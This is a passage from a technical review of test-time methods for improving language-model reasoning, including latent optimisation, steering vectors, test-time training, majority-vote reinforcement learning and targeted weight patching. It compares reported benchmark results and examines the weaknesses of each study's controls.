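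These runs are weak evidence that the gradient helps. Before the correct answer appears, the perfect verifier always returns −1, so the updates are the same as with no verifier and a fixed reward of −1. With the JSON prompt, that fixed reward gave 63.0% on GSM8K, barely above the 61.6% for chain-of-thought. The perfect verifier contributes only by stopping the loop at the first correct answer, which a loop with a fixed reward may move past because it never stops early.

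The perfect-verifier score is therefore the share of problems that the model gets right at least once in up to eleven attempts. A programmer with a good test suite can use a stopping rule like this, but someone with an unsolved maths problem can't, because they would need the answer to know when to stop.

### Placing the latents in the middle of the model

Yu and colleagues released GradCuit in August 2026. It moves the latents to where they influence every token of the answer. The program adds a fixed sentence after the prompt, "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step", and runs it through the first half of the model's layers. The resulting hidden states, about a dozen vectors, become the latents. The program adds an adjustable offset, initially zero, to the latents and passes the result to the remaining layers.

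Those layers contain attention, the operation through which a token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens. Since the latents come before the answer, attention carries their influence to every token in it. Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse, so for one sampled answer the gradient for latent $i$ is

$$\nabla_{z_i}J=R\sum_t\nabla_{z_i}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z).$$

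The sum runs over the whole answer, while LatentSeek's formula has one term for each latent. In the median example, the faulty return line would contribute directly to every latent's gradient, but so would the correct sorting line.

GradCuit also keeps the text readable, unlike LatentSeek. The model writes the entire answer itself while attending to slightly altered hidden states, and GradCuit never replaces a token directly. In one example from Yu and colleagues, LatentSeek's revised solution contained the phrase "that that" and was still wrong, while GradCuit's read normally and changed the answer from 20 to the correct 17.

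The model being repaired also acts as the verifier, using only the question and the final answer. The reward is 0 if it accepts the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The program makes up to ten updates and stops as soon as the model accepts an answer. If the model never accepts one, the program returns the model's last answer.

Yu and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GradCuit averaged 64.5% across these tests and both answer formats, 6.6 points above chain-of-thought and 3.7 above LatentSeek. Its accuracy was also less sensitive to step size than LatentSeek's. Across seven step sizes on MATH-500 with Llama 3.2 3B, GradCuit stayed between 51.4% and 53.8%, while LatentSeek ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%.

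In that model, the latents worked best when placed between a quarter and half of the way up the layers. The advantage over placing them at the input was clearest on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, it was half a percentage point, or one question.

Yu and colleagues also found that the words in the answer with the largest gradients were connecting words such as "because" and "therefore", which suggests that the latents affect how the model moves from one step to the next. But a large gradient shows only that a word's probability is sensitive to the latents, not that changes at that word corrected the answer.

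### How much the gradient contributes

Besides following a gradient, a repair loop perturbs the model, has it generate a new answer, and uses the verifier to decide when to stop. Any of these could correct an answer.

*Seek in the Dark* tests random noise as an alternative to the gradient, adding it to the latents once. This gave about 72% on GSM8K with the boxed prompt, slightly below chain-of-thought and far below LatentSeek's 83.3%. However, the comparison unfairly favors the gradient, because the noisy version got only one attempt while LatentSeek could keep trying until the model accepted an answer.

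GradCuit includes a better control, which keeps the whole loop, including the stopping rule, but moves the latents in a random direction at each step. On three of the models, with boxed answers, this control scored 60.6%, compared with 60.3% for LatentSeek, which uses a reward-guided gradient, and 64.0% for the full GradCuit.

The complete set of controls covers all five models, again with boxed answers. These are the averages for each test set:

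| Accuracy (%) | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K | MATH-500 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 30.2 | 85.4 | 66.1 | 60.5 |
| Added sentence, latents fixed | 32.9 | 86.4 | 66.8 | 62.0 |
| Latents moved at random | 36.0 | 87.6 | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| Latents moved by the gradient | 39.0 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 66.6 |

The added sentence raises accuracy by about 1.5 points on average, although it lowered accuracy in six of the fifteen combinations of model and test set. Moving the latents at random adds another 2.1 points. That gain includes the benefit of making more attempts and using the verifier to decide when to stop, since the version with fixed latents writes only one answer. Following the gradient adds another 2.4 points, about 40% of the total improvement. The gradient beat random movement in fourteen combinations and tied in one, so the advantage is fairly consistent, though each result comes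 from a single run.

It may not be an advantage of direction, though. Yu and colleagues note that they did not match the lengths of the random and gradient steps, and the mismatch appears to be very large. The gradient version uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step changes almost every number by about the learning rate, which is 0.001 here. In Llama 3.1 8B each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a dozen latents have about 49,000, and the length of the step is roughly

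$$0.001\times\sqrt{49{,}000}\approx 0.22.$$

The random step is more than 200 times shorter, with a total length of 0.001. Spread over 49,000 numbers, it is so small that rounding in the model's 16-bit arithmetic could erase much of it. The random version may therefore have worked mainly by changing the model's choice between nearly tied tokens, which led it to write a different answer that the verifier might accept.

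This makes the table harder to interpret, because some of the 2.4 points may come from longer steps, and random steps of the same length might do better or worse than the short ones. Another useful control would be to drop the latents and sample a fresh answer after each rejection, with the same verifier and stopping rule. Until someone runs these controls, 2.4 points is the best available estimate of what the gradient contributes, but it is uncertain.

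### Rewarding confidence

LatentSeek spends most of its running time generating a new answer after every update. Ye and colleagues avoid this with Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO), which finishes adjusting the latents before it generates or evaluates an answer.

LTPO adds a few placeholder tokens to the prompt and uses their input vectors as latents. At each step it adds random noise to the latents, passes the prompt through the model once, and measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are at the placeholders by averaging $-\log p$ over the $k$ most probable tokens. This average rises with confidence because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the others in the top $k$ become very improbable and their $-\log p$ grows. With $k=2$, for example, the average is 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 2.31 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

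If $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $R$ the confidence with the noise added, the update is

$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,R(h+\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is a score-function gradient that samples noise instead of a token. Ye and colleagues use one noise sample per step and subtract no baseline. Because the reward is always positive, each step moves the latents towards the sampled noise, and only somewhat further when the confidence is high, so their path is largely random.

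LTPO compensates by keeping the latents from the step with the highest confidence, which Ye and colleagues found works better than keeping the last ones. This selection probably accounts for a good part of LTPO's improvement. Ye and colleagues also treat the reward as non-differentiable, but the program calculates it from probabilities without choosing a token, so ordinary backpropagation could supply a much less noisy gradient.

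LTPO is much faster than LatentSeek. With Llama 3.1 8B, LTPO took 5.7 seconds per GSM8K problem, about the same as chain-of-thought, while LatentSeek took 49 seconds with the boxed prompt and 62 with the JSON prompt. On the 2024 AIME, where answers are longer, LTPO took 32 seconds per problem and LatentSeek took between 870 and 1,000. LTPO makes 20 passes over a short, fixed input and writes one answer, while LatentSeek may write eleven answers to the same problem.

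The gain in accuracy is less certain. Over five maths test sets, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 42.4% with chain-of-thought and 48.7% with LTPO, but adding the placeholders without adjusting them gave 45.9%. Of the remaining 2.7 points, 2.0 come from solving three more problems across two AIME papers, because each paper counts as much in the average as all of GSM8K. Ye and colleagues also tuned LTPO's settings for each test set. With the same settings for all five, the average was 46.8%, less than a point above the unadjusted placeholders.

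Confidence can also lead the search to a wrong answer. One MATH-500 problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. LTPO settled on 120, which contains a 1, with a confidence of 6.4. The latents that produced the correct answer, 2220, had a confidence of only 4.8. Ye and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this: a small step that raises confidence also raises the chance of a correct answer only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions,

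$$\nabla J_{\text{conf}}\cdot\nabla J_{\text{corr}}>0.$$

Nobody can check the condition while the program is running, because calculating $J_{\text{corr}}$ requires the correct answer. The published form of LTPO also doesn't accept external feedback, so it couldn't use the failed median test.

### Replacing the loop with one vector

Egbuna and colleagues go further and do all the optimisation in advance. For Amortized Latent Steering, they had a model answer 1,000 GSM8K problems and 500 competition problems, then sorted the answers into correct and incorrect ones. They averaged the hidden states in each group at the second-to-last layer and subtracted:

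$$v=\text{mean}(h_{\text{correct}})-\text{mean}(h_{\text{incorrect}}).$$

While the model writes a new answer, the program computes the cosine similarity between each hidden state $h$ and $v$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the similarity is below 0.1, the program replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$. This happened for about 30% of tokens. The method uses no backward pass and no verdict on the new answer, so the correction is the same whatever mistake the model is making.

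With steering, Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.0% on MATH-500 and took 5.2 seconds per problem. LatentSeek scored 75.4% and took 47.0 seconds, and chain-of-thought scored 76.0%. But when Egbuna and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$, $\alpha=0$ also gave 91.0%. At that setting the program adds nothing to the hidden states, so the vector can't be responsible for the 15-point gain over chain-of-thought. Something else must differ between the steering runs and the chain-of-thought runs.

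The other results are no better evidence for the vector. On GSM8K with boxed answers, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.3 increased Qwen's accuracy from 76.0% to 90.6%, but chain-of-thought scored 91.0%. On MATH-500 with JSON answers, Qwen scored 68.5% at $\alpha=0$, 1.8% at 0.3 and 67.5% at 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with any steady effect of steering. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored below chain-of-thought on both test sets when the prompt asked for boxed answers. With JSON answers on GSM8K, it scored 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for chain-of-thought and 83.6% for LatentSeek.

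A precomputed vector might still reproduce part of a repair loop's effect with far less compute. These experiments don't show that it does, and fixed vectors can have side effects on other abilities.

### Keeping latents near normal values

During training, a model's later layers only process hidden states that come from actual text. If an optimiser pushes a hidden state far outside that range, the later layers' output becomes unpredictable. A learned verifier that reads hidden states can fail in the same way, as with the frozen critic in CFRL.

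A common safeguard is to penalise distance from the starting point. The program maximises

$$J(z)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2,$$

where $z_0$ is the original latent and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, often called an anchor. The latent comes to rest where the two gradients cancel:

$$z-z_0=\frac{\nabla J(z)}{\lambda}.$$

The penalty ensures that the latent ends up no further from its original value than the gradient's size divided by $\lambda$. Without it, the latent could keep moving for as long as the reward kept rising. In statistical terms, the penalty is a prior under which hidden states become less plausible with distance from the original, following a bell curve of the same width in every direction. Actual hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so the prior only roughly describes normal values.

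LatentSeek and GradCuit have no anchor, though GradCuit stays close to its starting point because it takes at most ten small steps. *Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an anchor to a loop similar to LatentSeek's, for models that answer questions about images. The method applies one reward to latents whose tokens depend heavily on the image and another to latents where the model is uncertain which token to write. The remaining latents get no reward, so the anchor holds them near their original values. Like LatentSeek, the method turns its latents into tokens before the model continues. Abnormal vectors therefore never enter the later computation, and the anchor mainly protects the wording of the opening.

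Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, put the altered states straight back into the model, so for them the prior matters more. They work with base models, which have had no training in following instructions and tend to answer without showing any reasoning. They trained a small neural network $f$ to distinguish the hidden states of correct, worked solutions from those of direct or irrelevant answers. Whenever $f$ gives a state less than an even chance of belonging to a worked solution, the program climbs the gradient of

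$$\log f(h)-\lambda\,d(h,h_0),$$

where $d$ is half the squared distance from the original state. It adds a little random noise at each step and stops when $f$ reaches 0.9 or after 200 steps.

On GSM8K, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 11.3% to 18.2%, while three fixed steering vectors applied at the same layers gave between 13.4% and 15.9%. Gemma 7B rose from 21.6% to 28.8%, compared with 26.8% for the best fixed vector. Tailoring the update to each hidden state therefore seems to work somewhat better than adding the same vector everywhere. The method makes a model more likely to reason, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is right, because $f$ detects only the general look of a worked solution and nothing specific to the problem.

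The evidence for the prior is mixed. As Wang and colleagues increased $\lambda$ from 0 to 5, the hidden states stayed closer to their starting points, as the formula predicts. But the quality of the text dropped significantly above $\lambda=0.01$, even though staying closer should have made it more natural. This may be because a strong prior prevents $f$ from reaching 0.9, so the loop runs to its limit and adds noise at every step.

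### Comparisons with sampling

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to sample several answers and choose one. *Seek in the Dark* compares LatentSeek with sampling ten answers and keeping the one the model grades highest. With the JSON prompt on GSM8K, LatentSeek averaged 77.2% and sampling 66.7%, even though LatentSeek usually needed only one or two updates. Much of the gap comes from the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which scored 44.2% with LatentSeek and only 7.7% with sampling, below the 15.3% it scored with a single chain-of-thought answer. Without this model, the average gap shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.9.

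GradCuit's strongest baseline was a majority vote over five samples, which averaged 62.1%, compared with 64.5% for GradCuit and 60.8% for LatentSeek. Yu and colleagues point out that GradCuit wrote only 2.4 answers per problem on average, including the original. But GradCuit also has the model grade each answer, in a reply of up to 8,192 tokens, and runs a backward pass for each update, neither of which a majority vote needs. The vote was also at a disadvantage because it counted two answers as the same only if they matched character for character, and because its samples came from a fairly random setting, while GradCuit always took the most probable token.

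Ma and colleagues provide the closest comparison because each sampling baseline generates 16 answers, the same number as their own method. One baseline ranks its samples with the same reasoning reward that guides Ma and colleagues' latent updates. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B on three perception and three reasoning test sets.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen, perception | Qwen, reasoning | InternVL, perception | InternVL, reasoning |
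|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 65.4 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| LatentSeek with a reasoning reward | 64.8 | 66.3 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
| Samples ranked by the same reward | 67.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| Anchored latent updates | 68.0 | 69.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |

Updating the latents was more accurate than ranking samples in every column, but by only 0.2 to 2.0 points, and it required extra passes to score answers and find the image-dependent tokens. Accuracy levelled off after four updates. LatentSeek fell below plain chain-of-thought in three of the four columns, so an unsuitable reward can make acceptable answers worse.

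All of these comparisons use a model's own judgement as the verifier, whereas code and formal proofs can be checked exactly. The nearest evidence for exact verifiers is a run in *Seek in the Dark* with up to 256 updates per problem. Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 82.8% on MATH-500 after an average of 62 updates, while an earlier study got 81.8% from the same model with 256 samples. However, LatentSeek used the answer key in this run, while the sampling method used a learned reward model. If sampling could also have stopped at the first correct answer, it would have needed fewer samples and probably scored higher. For the median function, this would mean sampling until the tests pass, and none of these experiments compares latent updates with that.

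## Adjusting weights temporarily for one problem

Sampling until the tests pass treats every attempt as a fresh start, so the twentieth median function is no more likely to be right than the first. Test-time training tries to improve those odds by changing the model between attempts:

1. The model attempts the problem.
2. A verifier checks the attempt. If it passes, the program returns it.
3. If it fails, the program turns the verdict into a loss and updates a small set of weights, usually LoRA matrices.
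4. The updated model tries again from the original question.
5. When an attempt passes or the budget runs out, the program deletes the LoRA matrices, which restores the original model exactly.

### Learning from rejected attempts

Li, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Learning to Reason from Feedback at Test-Time*, introduce a version of this cycle called feedback-based test-time training, or FTTT. The verifier returns only right or wrong. A score-function gradient would lower the probability of the rejected answer, but FTTT instead trains the model to predict the verdict. After question $Q$ and failed attempt $A$, the loss is

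$$L=-\frac{1}{l}\log p(F\mid Q,A),$$

where $F$ is the sentence "Your answer is incorrect." and $l$ is its length in tokens. The hope is that a model that recognises a wrong solution will also be better at finding a right one. In an optional second part, the original model writes a summary of its mistakes, and the updated model learns to reproduce it.

This loss is only loosely connected to getting a correct answer. Because $F$ is the same after every failure, the model can reduce the loss by learning to call any answer incorrect, without learning anything about medians.

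Li and colleagues tested FTTT on maths and coding problems that each model had failed when always picking its most probable token. With up to 32 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B solved an average of 68.2% of them using FTTT and 66.7% using independent sampling with the same verifier. Mistral 7B solved 60.4% and 59.9%. These small gains were no larger than the variation between runs on most of the individual test sets. Some of the benefit could also come from perturbing the weights in any direction, which a control with random updates would test. But FTTT did far better than putting feedback in the prompt. Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and rewrite its answers, solved only 44.5% with Llama. On GSM8K, Self-Refine took 20 GPU hours, compared with about 4 for FTTT and 3 for sampling.

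Li and colleagues also built OpTune, a small network that learns how to turn a failure into a useful weight update. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product $\delta u^{\top}$, where $u$ is the vector entering the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. OpTune takes these two vectors, adjusts them and multiplies the results to get the update. Working with two vectors instead of a full matrix keeps it down to 439,000 parameters. Its training uses problems with known answers and minimises

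$$L=-\log p(y^*\mid Q,\,W+\Delta W),$$

so OpTune learns to propose updates $\Delta W$ that make the correct answer $y^*$ more probable.

Because OpTune has learned from solved problems, the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned in the usual way with LoRA and then allowed 32 samples. Across three test sets, OpTune scored 74.8% to this baseline's 70.7% with Llama, and 63.6% to 62.6% with Mistral. On competition maths with Mistral, it did worse than the baseline, scoring 48.9% to 51.2%.

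FTTT and OpTune both ignore everything a verifier reports beyond right or wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the error message as well. Their method, SDPO, adds the message to the prompt and has the model recalculate the probabilities of the tokens in its failed attempt. Each candidate token $v$ at position $t$ then gets the weight

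$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{p(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the attempt so far. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive weights and lowers that of the others.

Suppose the error message shows that the median test expected 2.5 and got 3. Given this message, the model should assign a higher probability to the check for even length than to the plain return statement, while its probability for the sorting line should hardly change. SDPO can therefore penalise only the faulty line and favour a specific replacement, neither of which is possible with a bare rejection. The updated model's prompt also doesn't contain the failed attempt, so the model can't copy it as the two Lean models did. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on competitive programming questions so hard that 64 samples had less than a 3% chance of including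 a correct program. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as independent sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

### A temporary vector fitted to the prompt

*SLOT* (2025) adapts a model to one problem without any attempt or verdict. It adds a single vector $\delta$ to the final hidden state of every token and chooses $\delta$ to make the prompt itself more probable:

$$L(\delta)=-\sum_i\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i,\delta).$$

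About three gradient steps are enough, and they take little compute because they involve only the model's output layer. The program then keeps $\delta$ fixed while the model generates its answer, and discards it afterwards.

The vector shifts the logits by the same amounts at every position, so SLOT makes some words more likely and others less likely throughout the answer. On GSM8K it boosted words such as "think" and "reasoning" and suppressed the end-of-text token most. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 66.2%, partly because the model followed the required answer format more often. The older Qwen 7B gained 4.2 percentage points on science and engineering questions in a Chinese exam set but lost 1.2 on the humanities.

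SLOT can't use the result of the failed median test, because its loss doesn't include the verdict. Running SLOT again on the same prompt would produce the same vector.

### Searching for one exceptional solution

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply reinforcement learning to a single scientific or engineering problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs a graded reward, such as how fast a program runs or how tight a mathematical bound is, and invalid solutions get a reward of 0. The aim is to find one solution better than any known, so the quality of the average attempt doesn't matter.

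Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which suits this aim badly. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1.2. Subtracting the mean of 0.8 gives weights of −0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The best attempt gets only twice the weight of the two mediocre ones, and training makes all three more likely. TTT-Discover instead maximises

$$J_\beta=\log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

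whose gradient weights each attempt by $e^{\beta R}/E[e^{\beta R}]$, minus a baseline of 1. With $\beta=10$, the weights become −1.00, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.15, so training now pushes the model away from the mediocre attempts too. A larger $\beta$ favours the best attempt more strongly. Too large a value makes early training unstable, while too small a value leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny, so the program adjusts $\beta$ for each starting point.

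TTT-Discover also builds on earlier attempts. It stores past solutions and asks the model to improve a selected one, choosing those with the highest

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from solution $s$ has earned, or the reward of $s$ itself if the program hasn't started from $s$ yet. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store, $n(s)$ is the number of times the program has built on $s$, $T$ is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the program returns to $s$, so the program also tries other starting points.

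Each run used the open model gpt-oss-120b and made 50 updates to a rank-32 LoRA. Before each update, the model made 64 attempts from each of eight starting solutions, so a full run took 25,600 attempts and cost about $500. The method fell short of the record on one of the problems below, a bound on an autocorrelation inequality. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
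|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU kernel, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

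In the geometry contest, TTT-Discover started from an AI-written program that would already have placed fifth. On a second kernel problem, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entries.

The comparison with 25,600 samples overstates what the weight updates contribute, because independent samples can't build on one another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two effects on the first kernel problem:

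| Method | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent samples | 5,352 |
| Training without reuse | 5,274 |
| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Reuse, with training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse, with training that favours the best attempt | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement and requires no gradient. Training on the average reward gave almost no further improvement, but training that favoured the best attempt cut the remaining runtime by 42%, enough to beat the best human kernel. These figures come from individual runs on one problem, so the size of the effect on other problems is uncertain.

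TTT-Discover in its present form can't repair the median function. It needs a reward that increases as solutions improve, and a test that only passes or fails doesn't provide one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call extending the method to pass/fail rewards the most important direction for future work.

### Rewarding the majority answer

An unsolved maths problem may have no verifier. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the model's most common answer in place of a verified one. The model answers each problem 64 times. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and GRPO then updates the weights. TTRL trains on a whole set of unlabelled test problems and keeps the updated weights throughout, so its changes are less temporary than those of the other methods here.

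The gains were large in maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish answers properly. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

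At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers being scattered. Most of them differ from the majority answer even when it is also wrong, so they correctly receive a reward of 0.

This figure makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose that out of 32 answers, five share the same mistake, two are correct and the other 25 are all different and wrong. The 25 get the right reward, so 78% of the rewards are accurate. But training reinforces only the five answers that share the mistake and makes the two correct ones less likely, so the mistake wins the next vote more easily.

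More votes don't help if the model prefers the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse problems with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability $\tfrac12-\gamma$, the majority of $m$ samples is wrong with probability at least

$$1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

If a model is right 40% of the time, a vote of 201 samples is wrong at least 98% of the time. The error can't be detected from the votes alone, because a strong majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding only strong majorities, which should help when answers are scattered but not when most of them share a mistake.

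*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses code execution as outside evidence. In its method, T3RL, a second language model rewrites each solution as a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. An answer that passes counts as several votes, five in the best-performing setting. A 1.5-billion-parameter checker was right only about 73% of the time, and giving extra votes to answers that passed worked more reliably than discarding every answer that failed. Running code catches arithmetic mistakes, but if a solution misreads the question, its program may repeat the error.

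T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test set. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also show how much of the improvement voting can achieve without training. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, original model | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| One answer after TTRL | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| One answer after T3RL | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 |
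| Majority of 16, original model | 19.2 | 49.4 | 65.0 |
| Tool-checked majority of 16, original model | 20.8 | 51.5 | 65.5 |

On the two competitions, tool-checked voting with the original model did as well as T3RL, and plain voting did better than TTRL. Training had a clear advantage only on MATH-500. Later answers also take less compute after training, since the trained model needs one sample where voting needs 16. This benefit disappears if the program resets the weights after each problem.

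Rewarding the majority answer did the clearest harm on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles with two characters. The original model solved 52.1% of them, TTRL reduced this to 48.6%, and T3RL, with a logic solver as its tool, raised it to 78.5%. Majority rewards probably hurt here because each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong answers can't scatter widely.

### When training beats more samples

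Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, found that sampling far outperformed test-time training on a different set of GPU kernel tasks. Barnes took the same open model that TTT-Discover used, trained it on 80 similar tasks, and tested it on five new ones. A kernel succeeded if it was correct and ran faster than a reference program. A single random sample succeeded 53.3% of the time, and the best of 16 succeeded 99.9% of the time. Test-time training, with one to five updates and a sampling budget meant to match, reached 30.6%.

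These figures aren't comparable, because the 30.6% is the success rate of single samples from the updated model, whereas the 99.9% counts the best of 16. Barnes gives 39.8% as the single-sample rate without updates, so training lowered the rate by about 9 points. In one training run for which Barnes lists results by task, each of the five tasks had at least one success among its 32 samples after every update, so choosing the best sample would have scored 100% as well. Training still showed no advantage over sampling alone, and it took longer, with the first update taking about 60 minutes in all compared with 42 for sampling.

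Barnes attributes the drop to over-sharpening, in which updates concentrate probability on mediocre solutions that succeeded early and make rare, excellent ones harder to find. This fits the weak effect of average-reward training in TTT-Discover. Barnes's direct evidence is less convincing. During training, the correlation between a kernel's improbability under the model and its speed moved from −0.20 to −0.28. A negative correlation means that the improbable kernels tended to be slower, but Barnes takes it to mean that the model became more confident in its worst kernels.

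Barnes suggests that TTT-Discover benefited from longer training because its rewards were sparse, but its kernel runs were also graded by speed. It more likely benefited because it made 400 times as many attempts per problem, reused solutions and favoured the best attempt. It also had to beat the best known kernel, a much harder target than a standard reference.

How often the model already succeeds matters a great deal. If each sample passes with probability $p$, then $k$ independent samples include at least one success with probability

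$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p=0.5$, five samples give a 97% chance of at least one success, so training can add little. At $p=0.0005$, even 64 samples give only a 3% chance. The programming questions where SDPO reduced the number of attempts by two-thirds were about this hard. Training can help at such low rates only if the failures contain information. With a pass-or-fail reward and no successes, GRPO's gradient is zero. SDPO avoids this by using error messages, and TTT-Discover by using graded rewards. When Barnes tried SDPO on the easier kernel tasks, adding execution feedback did not help. The success rate was 26.3% with it and 30.4% without it.

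There is no reliable rule for when to adjust the weights instead of drawing more samples. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) observes that the field mostly lacks a theory of how test-time training improves sampling. For the median function, though, a model that fails once will probably succeed within a few more samples, so there is no reason to adjust the weights.

### What discarding the update protects

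Deleting the update protects later requests from whatever the model learned on this one, including the effects of a wrong verdict. Barnes's experiments show that keeping an update can lower performance even on similar tasks. After training on the first five kernel tasks, the model's success rate on five others was 7.5%, compared with 17.5% without the update. When the model trained on those five others instead, its success rate on the first five was 31.3%, compared with 37.5% without the update.

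Resetting the model doesn't correct an answer it has already given. If the faulty median function passes a weak test suite, the user still has the faulty code after the reset.

Discarding the update also loses useful learning. Liao and colleagues report that after TTRL training on AIME alone, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 65.5% on MATH-500, twice its original 32.7%. Reinforcement learning on a single maths problem can also improve performance on others, according to earlier work that Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe. It is hard to predict whether an update will help with other problems, as in these maths examples, or hurt, as with the kernels.

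Losing the adjusted weights hardly matters for TTT-Discover, because the valuable result is the kernel or the mathematical construction, which can be saved as a file. But when many users run into the same bug, the program has to repeat the same repair each time.

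## Writing a lasting patch into selected weights

A patch removes the need to repeat the same repair. But the model also uses the changed weights for every other request, so patching methods try to change only a small part of the model and need a way to choose that part.

Most of them borrow a procedure from software debugging. When a test fails, a programmer looks for the lines of code most closely associated with the failure, edits them and runs the tests again. For a language model, the steps are:

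1. Find the tokens at which the model's answer goes wrong.
2. Score parts of the model by how much they contribute to those tokens, a step known as attribution.
3. Change the parts with the highest scores.
4. Rerun the failed test, along with others that the model used to pass.

Finding the wrong tokens usually requires a correct answer for comparison, so a rejection from the verifier isn't enough on its own. The verifier detects the failure and checks the repair, but the weight changes come from examples of what the model should have written. The procedure also assumes that the parts most responsible for an error are the best ones to change, which is usually true of lines of code but doubtful for a language model.

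### Feed-forward neurons

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The block consists of thousands of units called neurons. Neuron $j$ has an activation $k_j$, a number that depends on the current hidden state, and a write vector $w_j$, which is part of the model's weights and stays the same for every input. The block adds

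$$\sum_j k_j\,w_j$$

to the hidden state. A neuron whose activation is near zero adds almost nothing, while a strongly active one adds a large multiple of its write vector.

Suppose a neuron is active after the sorting line of the median function, and its write vector raises the logit of the plain return statement. A patch could change the write vector to raise the logit of the check for even length instead. The patch would have no direct effect on tokens where the neuron is inactive, which limits the damage. But the same neuron might be active after the sorting line of a function that returns the smallest element, where a check for even length would be a mistake.

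### Training one block at a time

In *IRepair*, Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) select whole transformer blocks, which are much larger than neurons. Each block comprises the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer. They wanted to make small models less toxic, so they were correcting a general tendency rather than a single wrong answer. They used 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations.

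In each training pass, the program takes a few toxic texts $x$ and calculates how sensitive their probability is to the weights $\theta_b$ of each block $b$:

$$S_b=\Big\|\nabla_{\theta_b}\Big(-\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)\Big\|_2.$$

It then trains only the block with the largest $S_b$, making the corresponding harmless texts more probable. In the stronger of two versions, the loss also penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. The program chooses a block again on each pass, and a full repair took about 3,000 to 5,000 passes, so the changes could spread across many blocks even though each pass altered only one.

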